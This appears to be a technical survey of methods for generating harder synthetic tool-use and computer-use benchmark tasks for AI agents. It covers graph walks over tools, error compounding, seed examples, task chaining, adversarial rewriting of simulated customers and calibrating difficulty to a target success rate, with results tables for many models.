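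A language model turns the finished chain into a request that doesn't reveal the tools' names or their order. It also writes a script that checks the final records, certain intermediate states and any information the assistant must report. The program replays the chain from the start and keeps the task only if every check passes. Checking intermediate states makes the scoring stricter than τ-bench's final-state check, but could fail an assistant that reaches the right result another way.

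Running every call proves that the chain works, but it doesn't prove that anyone would ask for it. In one of the largest sources, real services responded to requests written by language models, so a heavily weighted arrow may reflect what agents often do with synthetic requests rather than what people often need. The observed arrows were still useful for training. When Dong and colleagues replaced them with arrows that a language model judged sensible, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting tasks scored 37.8 on AutomationBench, down from 45.8. Without backtracking, the score fell to 41.0. They did not run this comparison on test tasks.

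### Easy tools and unused connections

Shi and colleagues argue that random walks on tool graphs tend to visit simple tools because these make up most of the graphs. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the difficulty of tools in three training sets from 1 to 5, based on how complex the tools' arguments and effects are and how much specialist knowledge they require. ToolLLM's set uses real services, while language models invented the tools in the other two, ToolACE and Nemotron. More than 80 percent of the tools scored 1 or 2, and at least three quarters only read information.

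In more than 90 percent of the ToolLLM examples, the longest chain of dependent calls was two calls or fewer. ToolLLM's services could have supported much longer chains, but its sampling method rarely produced them. A model rated the chain lengths, and Shi and colleagues validated its ratings leniently, counting agreement with at least one of two experts. Still, if most requests were simple lookups, that would help explain why ToolLLM's requests for several services from one category were no harder than its requests for a single service.

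To avoid this, Shi and colleagues plan their walks around difficult or highly connected tools. Their training examples average 5.47 calls and 4.26 dependencies, compared with at most 2.75 calls and 0.31 dependencies in the three older sets. ToolSpace's walks aren't biased toward difficult tools in this way, and 78 percent of the tools in its graph can't change records.

### How errors compound

In a simple model of how difficulty grows with task length, an assistant completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and the task fails if any step fails. The chance of completing all *n* steps is then $p^n$.

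| Success per step | 3 steps | 7 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 91% | 81% | 63% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 93% | 86% |

Longer tasks also make small differences between assistants easier to see. The two assistants in the table differ by two points on a single step, about 6 points on a three-step task, and 23 points on a 15-step task. Longer tasks therefore suit a test meant to separate strong assistants, since the leading models rarely fail at single calls.

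Real steps are not independent, however, so an estimate that assumes independence can be too high or too low. TaskBench (Shen et al.) reports how often GPT-4's plan matched the entire reference graph for each number of tools. For comparison, the last column below shows the rate expected if steps were independent, which is the one-tool rate raised to the power of the number of tools.

| Tools in the solution | Exact matches | Predicted from one tool |
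|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 85% | 92% |
| 3 | 60% | 89% |
| 6 | 39% | 79% |
| 10 | 31% | 68% |

GPT-4 did much worse on plans with several tools than its one-tool success rate would predict if each step succeeded or failed independently. One-tool tasks don't require connecting tools, so success on them is a poor guide to success at each step of a longer plan. For plans with at least three tools, a steady success rate of 0.84 to 0.89 per tool fits the results fairly well. GPT-4 is an old model, and the test only asked for plans, so it received no error messages that might have led it to correct its mistakes.

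An assistant that executes its tool calls can recover from some errors. If Priya's assistant searches her email for "Thomas" instead of "Tomas", it gets no results and can try again, and the failed search doesn't affect the final-state check. But if it pays the wrong Tomas, it can't undo the payment. The formula therefore works better if *n* counts only the steps where a mistake would be permanent.

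Mistakes also cluster in particular runs, because an assistant that misunderstands a request at the start may get eight of its ten steps wrong. If an assistant got every step wrong in 3 percent of its runs and every step right in the rest, its average success per step would still be 0.97. But it would complete 97 percent of tasks whatever their length, while the formula gives 63 percent for 15-step tasks.

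### Longer tasks and more changes to records

Keren and colleagues split their generated tasks into short and long groups by the number of tool calls in the reference solution, leaving out those of middling length. Accuracy was 13 to 20 points lower on the long tasks across the airline, retail and telecom domains. They also split the airline and retail tasks by the share of calls that change records, known as writes. Accuracy was 16 to 31 points lower on tasks with a high share of writes. Telecom tasks couldn't be compared this way because their reference solutions list only writes.

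Both results fit the argument about permanent mistakes. A lookup matters only if the assistant uses it to choose a later action, but every write must have the right arguments or the final records will be wrong. So a task with ten lookups and one write may be easier than one with four writes.

The comparison has weaknesses, though, because Keren and colleagues sorted finished tasks instead of varying one property at a time. Long tasks may also have more writes. A later stage of their pipeline checks each write for ways to mislead the assistant, so tasks with many writes offer more places for such traps, which may account for some of the 16 to 31 points.

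The length of the reference solution is also an imperfect measure of the work a task requires. In the generated shop tasks, the reference solutions average 10.7 calls. Keren and colleagues took the shortest successful run for each task, or the reference solution if every assistant had failed, and these averaged 9.2 calls, so some of the reference calls were unnecessary. A generator that pads its reference solutions with extra lookups makes its tasks look harder than they are.

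Dong and colleagues tested a larger increase in difficulty. They applied ToolSpace to AutomationBench and to the banking tasks in Sierra's τ³-Bench, added related tools from outside each benchmark, and drew walks with a larger *L* and *K*. After an expert review, they had 300 tasks for AutomationBench Pro and 98 for τ³-Bench Banking Pro. All seven models they tested did worse on the new versions (scores in percent):

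| Model | AutomationBench | AutomationBench Pro | Banking | Banking Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.2 | 26.3 | 51.5 | 35.7 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 50.8 | 24.7 | 46.4 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 60.5 | 22.3 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.8 | 20.0 | 50.3 | 35.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 52.5 | 22.7 | 40.2 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 49.7 | 24.0 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 37.1 | 12.2 |

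Scores fell by 11 to 38 points on AutomationBench and by 14 to 26 on the banking tasks. The models also made more calls per task, with averages rising from 26.8–43.6 on the original AutomationBench to 56.3–60.6 on the Pro version, and from 23.1–32.2 to 27.3–36.3 on the banking tasks. These counts include any wasted calls, so they don't measure the length of the reference solutions. The original scores mostly come from a public leaderboard, and differences in test conditions could account for part of the drop in scores.

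The harder Pro version of AutomationBench is not clearly a better test. Its seven scores span only 8 points, compared with 31 on the original. With 300 tasks and scores around 24 percent, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the test can't reliably rank the top few models. On the banking tasks, the span instead grew from 18 to 25 points, but with 98 tasks, the standard error is still four or five points for most of the models.

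### Does breadth matter apart from length?

The number of tool categories in a task can vary independently of the number of calls. Priya's request needs five calls in three applications. Another five-call request might use only her calendar, with the assistant finding a free hour, moving two events, cancelling a third and inviting a guest.

The broader task may be harder even at the same length, because the assistant has more tools to choose from and has to carry facts between applications that may identify people differently, such as by email address in one and payee name in another. Each application may also have its own rules. But breadth adds little difficulty when the parts are independent, as when a user asks for the weather and the football scores, which are two easy tasks from different categories.

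None of the experiments described here varies the number of categories while holding the number of calls fixed. ToolLLM's three types of request vary in the range of services they cover, but the team didn't match them for length. In TaskBench, each tool appears only once in a solution, so the number of different tools always equals the number of calls. TASTE draws each task from a single domain. Dong and colleagues raised *L* and *K* together.

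The number of calls and the number of different tools also rise together in an example from *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which generated tools in 100 fields and a few dozen tasks that use some of them. Claude Sonnet 4 reliably solved the tasks that needed fewer than eight calls. It failed a task about returning a pair of running shoes, which needed 19 calls to 11 different tools. The cause could be the number of calls, the number of tools, or the limit of 30 turns, which left little room for mistakes.

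To test breadth separately, Dong and colleagues trained the same 35-billion-parameter model on tasks from increasing fractions of ToolSpace's environments. Its AutomationBench score rose from 9.2 with one sixteenth of the environments to 33.8 with one eighth. On the banking tasks, the largest gain came with the full set, which raised the score from 19.6 to 34.0. A model may therefore learn more from a wider range of environments, but these results don't show whether a single task becomes harder when it involves more environments.

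Something besides the number of calls probably made the new banking and AutomationBench tasks harder. The seven models averaged about 47 percent on the original banking tasks, and the midpoint of the range of calls rose from about 28 in those tasks to 32 in the new ones. If errors compounded at a constant rate per call, four extra calls would lower the average by about 5 points, but it fell by 19. The same calculation for AutomationBench gives an expected fall of about 18 points, and the actual fall was 28. The extra environments could be the cause, but the new versions also have unfamiliar tools, different requests and different checks.

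## What do simpler examples add as seeds?

Once the tools for a task are chosen, the language model writing it still has to decide how long the request should be, how much the customer should reveal and how to set out the solution. Most teams therefore give the model some existing tasks, known as seeds, as examples. These are usually easier than the tasks the team wants, so they could make the new tasks too easy.

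### Three meanings of "seed"

A *seed example* is a finished task included in the generator's prompt as a model for new tasks. Suppose the example is the request "Move my dentist appointment to next Friday", followed by the two tool calls that do it. The new task may be on a different topic, but it will probably also be a one-sentence request with a short solution.

A *starting task* is an easy task that the generator turns into a harder one. For example, a starting task about a dentist appointment might become one that asks the assistant to move the appointment to the first Friday without a rehearsal and to email the dentist's office.

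A *random seed* is a number that fixes a program's random choices, not an example for a model to imitate. With the same number, the program draws the same profile, tools and examples, so a team can rebuild a prompt exactly.

### What a generator learns from examples

For ToolLLM, Qin and colleagues had experts write 12 seed examples for requests that use one service and 36 for requests that use several. Each example pairs some tools with the requests an expert would write for them. A program picks three examples at random for each prompt, so the smaller pool allows 220 combinations and the larger allows 7,140.

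The rest of the prompt describes the job, documents the sampled tools and lists further requirements. ChatGPT writes ten requests at a time, and the last three must be long and complicated. It must also invent exact details, such as a road name instead of "an address". The examples show how much detail is enough, which is hard to put into a rule.

Examples also show which tools belong together, and they can be misleading about this. ToolLLM's task description for requests that use several services includes an example request that combines basketball news, cat facts and a hotel search. The user wants to name a cat after Kobe Bryant, needs news and facts for inspiration, and is looking for somewhere to hold a party. None of the calls depends on another's result. ChatGPT may have followed this pattern, which would help explain why the ToolLLM examples have so few dependencies between calls.

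A model that imitates seed examples gets the form of a task right more reliably than the answer. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which popularized seed examples, checked 200 of the tasks its model had written. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58 percent. The model was the original GPT-3, and current models make fewer such errors, but in a tool-use test a wrong answer means a wrong reference solution.

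Sometimes a model can't learn even the format of a task from examples. When Wu and colleagues built Seal-Tools, seed examples were enough for ChatGPT to write requests that need one tool, but when requests needed several, it usually muddled the format of the calls. The team therefore had ChatGPT first choose tools that fit together and then fill in the blanks in a ready-made list of calls.

### A prompt skeleton

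The skeleton below combines the parts of the ToolLLM prompt with slots for a user profile and an environment state. A program fills the slots in braces before each call to the model.

```
JOB
Write one request that this person could make today, given these
records. Then write the tool calls that fulfill it.

PERSON
{user profile}

RECORDS
{environment state}

TOOLS
{name, arguments and returned result of each sampled tool}

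EXAMPLES
{seed example 1}
{seed example 2}
{seed example 3}

REQUIREMENTS
Refer only to people and things in the records.
Do not name the tools or internal identifiers in the request.
Follow the layout of the examples, but not their topics or length.

OUTPUT
{request} {tool calls with arguments} {expected final records}
```

For Priya Raman, the first two slots would hold her preferences and her twelve records. The examples should come from other people with other problems, because if one of them also involved a corrected invoice, the model might well write about an invoice again.

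### Mixing human and generated examples

Wang and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote. Each prompt showed the model eight instructions, six written by people and two that the model had generated in earlier rounds. The generated instructions brought in new topics, and the fixed share of human-written ones kept the model from imitating mainly itself. Fixing that share mattered more as the pool grew. By the end, the pool held 52,445 generated instructions, and if all eight had been drawn at random, fewer than 3 percent of prompts would have included a human-written one.

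A new instruction joined the pool only if its similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. The measure, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, ignoring any words in between. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual form of the score is

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Suppose the pool already contains "Pay Tomas what I owe him for the lighting".

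| New instruction | Shared words | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Tomas what I owe him for the sound | 8 | 0.89 | Rejected |
| Pay Anna what I owe her for the catering | 6 | 0.67 | Kept |
| Settle my debt to Tomas for the lamps | 3 | 0.35 | Kept |

The last instruction describes essentially the same task as the original, but it easily passes the filter. The filter rejects the first instruction, which could describe a very different task if the records included a dispute over the sound equipment. The filter suits Self-Instruct's text-only tasks better than tool-use tasks because it doesn't take the records or the required calls into account.

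### Why seeds are easy, and how they pull

People write mostly easy instructions, as *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found in a large collection of conversations that users had shared. The paper suggests that few of the people who write instructions for training data are experts, that complex instructions take a lot of effort, and that writers get tired. For tool use, people must also write the solution and the check. A hard example with all its records also takes up far more of the prompt than an easy one.

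A generator that imitates easy tasks will tend to write easy tasks, and asking it for harder ones may not help much. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) describes having a model write test items at specified levels of difficulty, but the resulting levels differed little. The seeds' topics can also limit difficulty. In *InfoSynth* (2026), which generates programming problems, the model struggled to write hard problems that were not conceptually close to its seeds. Filtering for more novel and varied problems made the set easier.

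Each seed may constrain a new item less when the item is made from several. *LinkQA* (2025) compares questions made from one, two or three seeds that share a point of knowledge. Those made from two or three resembled one another less, and about 10 percent more of them were very difficult. This may be because a question has to connect its seeds, which takes an extra step of reasoning. Tool-use tasks might not benefit in the same way, because a request can include two errands without connecting them.

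Few experiments of this kind involve tool use, and none of these three do. Their results therefore give only a rough idea of how many examples to show a model that writes tool-use tasks, or how hard those examples should be.

### Rewriting an easy task

The alternative is to use easy tasks as material. Xu and colleagues introduced a method called Evol-Instruct, which makes training data by having ChatGPT rewrite an instruction repeatedly. Each time, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random. Five of them make the instruction harder:

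- add a constraint
- ask about the subject in more depth
- replace general concepts with specific ones
- require more steps of reasoning
- add complicated input, such as a table or code

The sixth asks for a new instruction in the same field, about as long and as hard but on a rarer subject. Each harder version may be only "a bit harder" than the last and may add at most 10 to 20 words, because the team feared that suddenly adding many very complex instructions would make the trained model worse at ordinary ones. Four rounds turned 52,000 instructions into 250,000. Those 52,000 had grown from 175 hand-written tasks.

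A rewrite fails if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if the reply to it has no content. It also fails if the reply is under 80 words and contains "sorry", which the team takes as a sign that the model couldn't handle the task. Like CrossEnv's filter for training tasks, this rule would remove some of the hardest tasks from a test.

Evol-Instruct also changes only the text. If a rewrite added "but only if it comes to less than £250" to Priya's request, the assistant should no longer pay Tomas Novak his £280. The old reference solution would still make the payment, and the old check would fail an assistant that correctly withheld it. A pipeline for tool-use tasks has to change the request, records, solution and check together.

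### Chaining easy tasks

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, avoid writing a long solution at all. They build long tasks out of short ones that an AI agent has already completed. The agent works on a simulated Ubuntu desktop called OSWorld, with real applications, so its tools are mouse clicks and keystrokes instead of named functions. The pipeline produced over 6,000 tasks for training and testing, at about $0.60 each. It works as follows:

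1. A model receives a persona and a picture of the screen, and proposes a task that takes about five actions.
2. An agent attempts it, with a limit of ten steps.
3. Another model examines the screenshots and judges whether the agent succeeded. If it only partly succeeded, a further model rewrites the description to match what the agent actually did.
4. A model looks at the resulting screen and the tasks so far, and proposes a small next task.
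5. After several rounds, a model merges the subtasks into one request.

The number of merged subtasks, from one to six, is the difficulty level. At level 6 the tasks average 45 steps.

Xie and colleagues attribute the method's success to what they call information asymmetry. The generating agent does one small task at a time, starting each from a screen on which the earlier work is already done. If it fails, the pipeline can propose something simpler. The tested agent receives the whole goal at once and must complete every part in a single run from the beginning. The pipeline can therefore use an agent to generate and check a task that the same agent would probably fail if given the whole task at once.

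To test this, the team also had the model write long instructions in one go and kept the ones the generating agent could complete. They then gave both kinds of task to GPT-5.1, running in Agent S3, a program that helps a model plan and check its own work.

| Tasks | Generating agent completed | GPT-5.1 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written whole, 5–10 actions | 64% | 60% |
| Written whole, 10–20 actions | 33% | 51% |
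| Written whole, 20–30 actions | 11% | 48% |
| Chain of one subtask | 65% | 62% |
| Chain of three | 57% | 20% |
| Chain of six | 52% | 14% |

When the team kept only the long instructions that an agent could complete, the remaining ones were easy, and GPT-5.1 solved about half of them at every length. Chaining avoided this problem because only the individual subtasks had to be easy. However, the gap at the bottom of the table is partly due to length, since the longest instructions written as a single task aimed at 20 to 30 actions, while chains of six subtasks average 45.

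The asymmetry is also smaller than it sounds, because the model that merges the subtasks must keep every number and fact they used, so the request often lists the steps in order. In one chain, a teenager wants to confront a parent about investments in fossil fuels. The full request asks for an article on the subject, a text file with three greener investments and a quotation, and a spreadsheet with the values 200 and 20, from which the agent should start a pivot table. The tested agent hardly has to plan and mainly needs to carry out a long list of steps without a mistake.

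This example also shows how a chain can drift. Each subtask is a plausible next step, but comparing two numbers doesn't require a pivot table. The sixth subtask, starting a pivot table, repeats the end of the fifth, so the level 6 request adds nothing to the level 5 request. Repetition like this may be one reason scores stop falling. GPT-4.1 in Agent S3 solved 36 percent of the tasks at level 1 and 10 percent at level 6. If it had an independent 36 percent chance of solving each subtask, it would have solved only 0.2 percent of the chains of six.

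Errors by the judging model are another possible reason. The judge agreed with people on 88 percent of ordinary runs, but when Xie and colleagues altered successful runs so that they narrowly missed the goal, it passed 12 percent of them. Scores as low as 10 or 14 percent may therefore include some failed runs that the judge passed.

### Where computer-use agents stand now

In mid-2025, models without a supporting program solved few of these tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 18 percent at level 1 and 4 percent at level 6, and GPT-4.1 solved none above level 3. People solved 70 percent of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks.

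Agents have become much better since then. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists August 2026 scores of 86.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2 percent for the best agent system on OSWorld's own tasks, which people wrote for the same simulated desktop. These tasks typically take 10 to 15 steps by Xie and colleagues' count, fewer than AgentSynth's longest tasks.

Agents still struggle with long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7 percent without it, in a run that used modified tasks and grading. OpenAI reported 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, also with partial credit. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and found that they still misplace clicks, a common failure in AgentSynth's tests. Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7 percent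 on that test. None of these scores measures how a current agent would do on a chain of six subtasks, but the 4 percent from 2025 is certainly out of date.

### Turning new tasks into seeds

A generator can also reuse its own harder tasks as the next starting tasks. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* to make training data for agents that type commands into a terminal. A model takes a working task, extends the reference solution, adapts the files and software to it, and only then updates the check and the instruction. A program runs the new solution in a fresh copy of the environment. Tasks that pass this run and a check for hidden requirements can become starting tasks for the next round.

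Fifteen rounds turned 639 tasks into 37,484, at about $0.05 per task. Between the first round and the last, the median solution grew from 40 commands to 244, while the median instruction grew only from 85 words to 122. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote the tasks, solved 90 percent of a sample from the first round in at least one of four attempts, but only 2.5 percent of a sample from the last. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fell about as steeply, so the later tasks were also harder for a model that hadn't written them.

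Before the full run, Li and colleagues tested whether replacing the seeds helps. This is one of the few seed experiments that involve tool use. One version of the pipeline used the original tasks as seeds in every round, and another used the newest tasks. They also compared writing the solution first with writing the instruction first. The table shows the average share of new tasks that passed validation over three rounds.

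| | Original seeds every round | Newest tasks as seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction first | 41.8% | 55.0% |
| Solution first | 65.9% | 74.1% |

Starting with the solution made a larger difference than replacing the seeds. The new seeds added 8 to 13 points, possibly because tasks that have already passed through the pipeline suit it better. This small pilot measured whether the tasks worked, not how hard they were. In the first round, both versions had only the original seeds, yet their results differed by 2 to 4 points, which gives an idea of the noise.

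Reuse gradually reduces the number of original tasks that have descendants, even though the pipeline limits how many seeds can come from one parent or category. Of the 639 original tasks, 363 had descendants in the first round and 218 in the last. Li and colleagues report that the mix of subjects stayed almost constant over the 15 rounds, but they classify each task by the subject of its original ancestor, so a task about networks that descended from one about databases would still count under databases.

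## How can a generator raise difficulty to a chosen level?

Li and colleagues made their terminal tasks harder by lengthening the solutions. A generator can also keep the solution the same and make it harder to find, by planting misleading records, such as the second Tomas in Priya's inbox, or by making the user less helpful. The original solution and check still work after these changes, but they might not after Evol-Instruct rewrites a task.

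### Rewriting a task around a fixed solution

TASTE, the method that Keren and colleagues used to write their airline, shop and telecom tasks, ends with a stage of this kind. It starts from a base version of each task, in which the user asks for one thing at a time and volunteers every detail. Gemini-3-Pro then makes the task harder in three calls:

1. The model examines each call in the solution that changes records. For each one, it picks one or two ways to mislead the assistant from a catalog that the team wrote. It also plans how the user will react to different replies, and lists the decoy records it needs.
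2. The model writes the decoys, and a program adds them to the existing records.
3. The model rewrites the user's brief so that the user carries out every trick in the plan.

Tasks with longer solutions get more tricks. A solution of three to five calls gets two or three tricks, and a solution of 11 or more calls gets five to seven. Two rules are meant to keep the task solvable. False claims must be about things the assistant can look up, and the user may argue but must eventually accept the right answer. If the new version repeatedly fails an automatic solvability test, the pipeline tries a milder rewrite without decoys, and if that fails too, it keeps the base task. The finished benchmark can therefore include some tasks with few or no tricks.

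The catalog has three families of tricks: misleading details, pressure to break the shop's policy, and withheld information. All three appear in a task about a shop customer named Alice Vance. The task has two versions, and in both the assistant should switch the payment for her headphones to a gift card, cancel an order for a cable, and update her address.

| | Base version | Rewritten version |
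|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | Alice gives the number of the order to cancel | She asks the assistant to cancel "my cable order" |
| Misleading details | She asks to pay with her gift card | She insists on a PayPal account that isn't on file, and gives in after a second refusal |
| Misleading details | One order is up for cancellation | There are two cable orders, and she first insists on the one that it is too late to cancel |
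| Pressure to break policy | She says she ordered the cable by mistake, which the shop accepts as a reason | She says it's too expensive, and asks for 10 percent off her other order if the assistant accepts that |

Some of these traps are weaker than they look. If the assistant tries to cancel the wrong cable order, Alice's brief has her object that it has already shipped and that she means the other one. An assistant that announces its plans before acting will therefore be corrected before it makes the mistake.

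Keren and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting alone by running two assistants on the original and rewritten airline and shop tasks. Success was 36 to 55 percent lower on the tasks rewritten by Gemini 3 and 16 to 37 percent lower on those rewritten by GPT-5.2. The team chose Gemini 3 because its versions were harder, although the larger drop could also mean that it broke more tasks.

The table shows how six assistants did on single attempts at a corrected edition of the older, human-written tasks and at the finished generated tasks.

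| Assistant | Simulated user | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.58 → 0.21 | 0.79 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.44 |
| Qwen-32B | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
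| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 → 0.56 | 0.87 → 0.55 | 0.94 → 0.61 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.66 → 0.36 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 → 0.34 | 0.69 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| Qwen-32B | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.39 | 0.28 → 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | GPT-5.2 | 0.48 → 0.36 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.80 → 0.61 |

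Gemini-3-Flash's single-attempt scores fell from 0.72–0.94 to 0.34–0.61. Keren and colleagues summarize the drop as 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, which slightly overstates it. Their first range omits the 0.72, and the 0.28 is a pass^3 score, the share of airline tasks solved in all of three attempts. Scores fell in 31 of the 33 comparisons, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 8 to 13 points, while Gemini-3-Flash lost 26 to 44.

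The generated tasks also have longer solutions (the airline average grew from 2.8 calls to 11.4), so these drops don't measure the effect of difficult users alone. Only the comparison of base and rewritten versions separates the two causes, and it covers two assistants and leaves out telecom.

Tasks can become much harder without a difficult user. AppWorld, a test in which the assistant writes code to operate simulated apps, has no simulated user. Keren and colleagues generated 50 base tasks for it and then hardened them. Four assistants solved 84 to 86 percent of the base tasks and 50 to 60 percent of the hardened ones. The base tasks hardly separated the assistants. DeepSeek-3.1 solved 84 percent of them but only 42 percent of a sample of 24 original AppWorld tasks, so without hardening, the generated test would have been easier than the original.

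### Vague, changing and impossible requests

An assistant that fails Alice Vance's task could have fallen for any of half a dozen tricks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Task*, test three kinds of difficulty separately. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the shop from τ²-Bench and record 1,000 series of tool calls. A model then turned the useful ones into requests of three kinds:

- In an ambiguous request, the user leaves out a necessary fact, such as which order to change, and reveals it only if the assistant asks.
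- In a changing request, the user switches goals partway through, for example from returning an item to exchanging it, or raises a second issue.
- In an infeasible request, the user wants something that the policy forbids or the tools can't do.

After filtering, the team had 473 ambiguous, 279 changing and 347 infeasible tasks. The infeasible ones need a different check, because the user's goal can't serve as the target. To pass one, the assistant must make every call on the task's required list and none on its forbidden list. For example, if a customer wants to cancel an order that has already arrived, the assistant must look up the order but not try to cancel it. A final-state check would miss such an attempt, because the shop's software rejects it and the records stay the same.

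As a control, the team also ran a general version of the ambiguous tasks, in which the user may volunteer the missing facts. The table gives each model's pass^1 score and then its pass^3 score.

| Model | General | Ambiguous | Changing | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.41 |
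| Qwen3-8B | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.59 / 0.52 | 0.34 / 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.26 / 0.16 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.31 |

Vagueness hardly affected the two larger models on a single attempt, but it made them less consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than 3 points on one attempt and more than 8 on three. One possible reason is that it usually, but not always, asked for the missing fact. The small models lost much more.

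The changing and infeasible tasks are harder to interpret because, although they come from the same exploration, a different subset of them survived the filters, and the infeasible ones follow different scoring rules. Qwen3-4B did better on infeasible requests than on ambiguous ones, while the other three models did worse, so a generator has no single ranking of these difficulties to use as a scale.

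A small amount of training removed much of the difficulty. After training on 2,872 successful runs from similar generated tasks, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.26 to 0.69 on ambiguous requests and from 0.40 to 0.58 on infeasible ones. These models are all old now, so the tasks may be considerably easier for current assistants.

The simulated user also adds difficulty. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which turns well-defined AppWorld tasks into ones that require a conversation, warns that if the model playing the user can steer the conversation freely, results become very sensitive to the choice of that model. It is then unclear whether the assistant or the user caused a failure. *AppWorld-UL* therefore gives the simulated user a fixed list of facts that the assistant lacks and checks each of the assistant's questions against it. The list also makes it possible to measure whether the assistant found out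 everything it needed.

### Aiming at a success rate

None of these methods is designed to reach a particular level of difficulty. A pipeline has many settings to adjust. Tang and colleagues, for example, can change the number of tools, the expected conversation length and the amount of guidance the assistant gets, from several paragraphs to a single sentence. They can also grade more strictly, which lowers scores without changing the task. But it's hard to predict how much any of these changes will lower an assistant's success rate, so someone has to measure it.

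Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, automate the measuring and adjusting with a method called BeTaL. It requires a task template with adjustable settings, a program that generates tasks with known answers from those settings, a *target model* to test, and a desired success rate $\rho$. A second model, the designer, chooses the settings. The loop runs as follows:

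1. The designer reads a description of the template, the desired success rate and the results of earlier rounds, and proposes new settings.
2. A program generates a small batch of tasks with those settings.
3. The target model attempts them and achieves a success rate $\hat\rho$.
4. The program records the gap $|\hat\rho - \rho|$ and returns to step 1.

After ten rounds, the program keeps the settings with the smallest gap.

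One of the three templates produces airline bookings in the style of τ-bench. Its settings include the number of actions (one to six), passengers (one to three) and bags (none to three), whether connecting flights are allowed, and whether the customer wants the cheapest flight, the earliest arrival or both. An invented run that aims for 50 percent might begin like this:

| Round | Settings | Solved | Gap |
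|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 actions, 3 passengers, connections allowed | 5 of 30 | 33 points |
| 2 | 2 actions, 1 passenger, direct flights only | 24 of 30 | 30 points |
| 3 | 4 actions, 2 passengers, direct flights only | 16 of 30 | 3 points |

The other two templates involve finding a sequence of arithmetic operations and tracking objects on a rotating board. Dsouza and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the target model and aimed for success rates of 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent. They compared BeTaL with three other ways to choose settings. One is a random search that sometimes varies settings that came within 10 points of the goal. In the other two, the designer proposes settings without feedback, and either a short trial or a statistical prediction picks the best. They then generated a larger set of tasks with the chosen settings and measured the gap again. With GPT-5 as the designer, the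 average gaps in percentage points were:

| Method | Arithmetic | Board | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeTaL | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Random search with memory | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| Best of ten by trial | 11.7 | 30.3 | 20.8 |
| Best of ten by prediction | 22.2 | 31.2 | 16.7 |

The paper describes BeTaL as two to four times better than the alternatives, but BeTaL's gaps in this table are only about one and a half times smaller than those of the random search, which doesn't use a language model. The 95 percent confidence intervals for BeTaL's three results are also wide, at about 8 to 13 points either side. Claude Opus 4.1 was a better designer for the airline template, with an average gap of 7.7 points.

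Small samples explain part of the remaining gap. The final airline sets had 50 tasks each, so even perfect settings would have missed the four goals by nearly 5 points on average by chance. Chance also makes the search look more precise than it is, because the smallest of ten noisy gaps is usually small partly by luck. GPT-5's best airline settings missed the goal by an average of 5.3 points during the search and 13.2 points on new tasks. A team should therefore always measure the chosen level again on new tasks.

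Feedback clearly helped. Even strong models were poor judges of how hard a task would be for another model. When they had to choose airline settings in one step, without feedback, GPT-5 missed the target difficulty by 23.6 points on average and Grok 4 missed it by 31.9.

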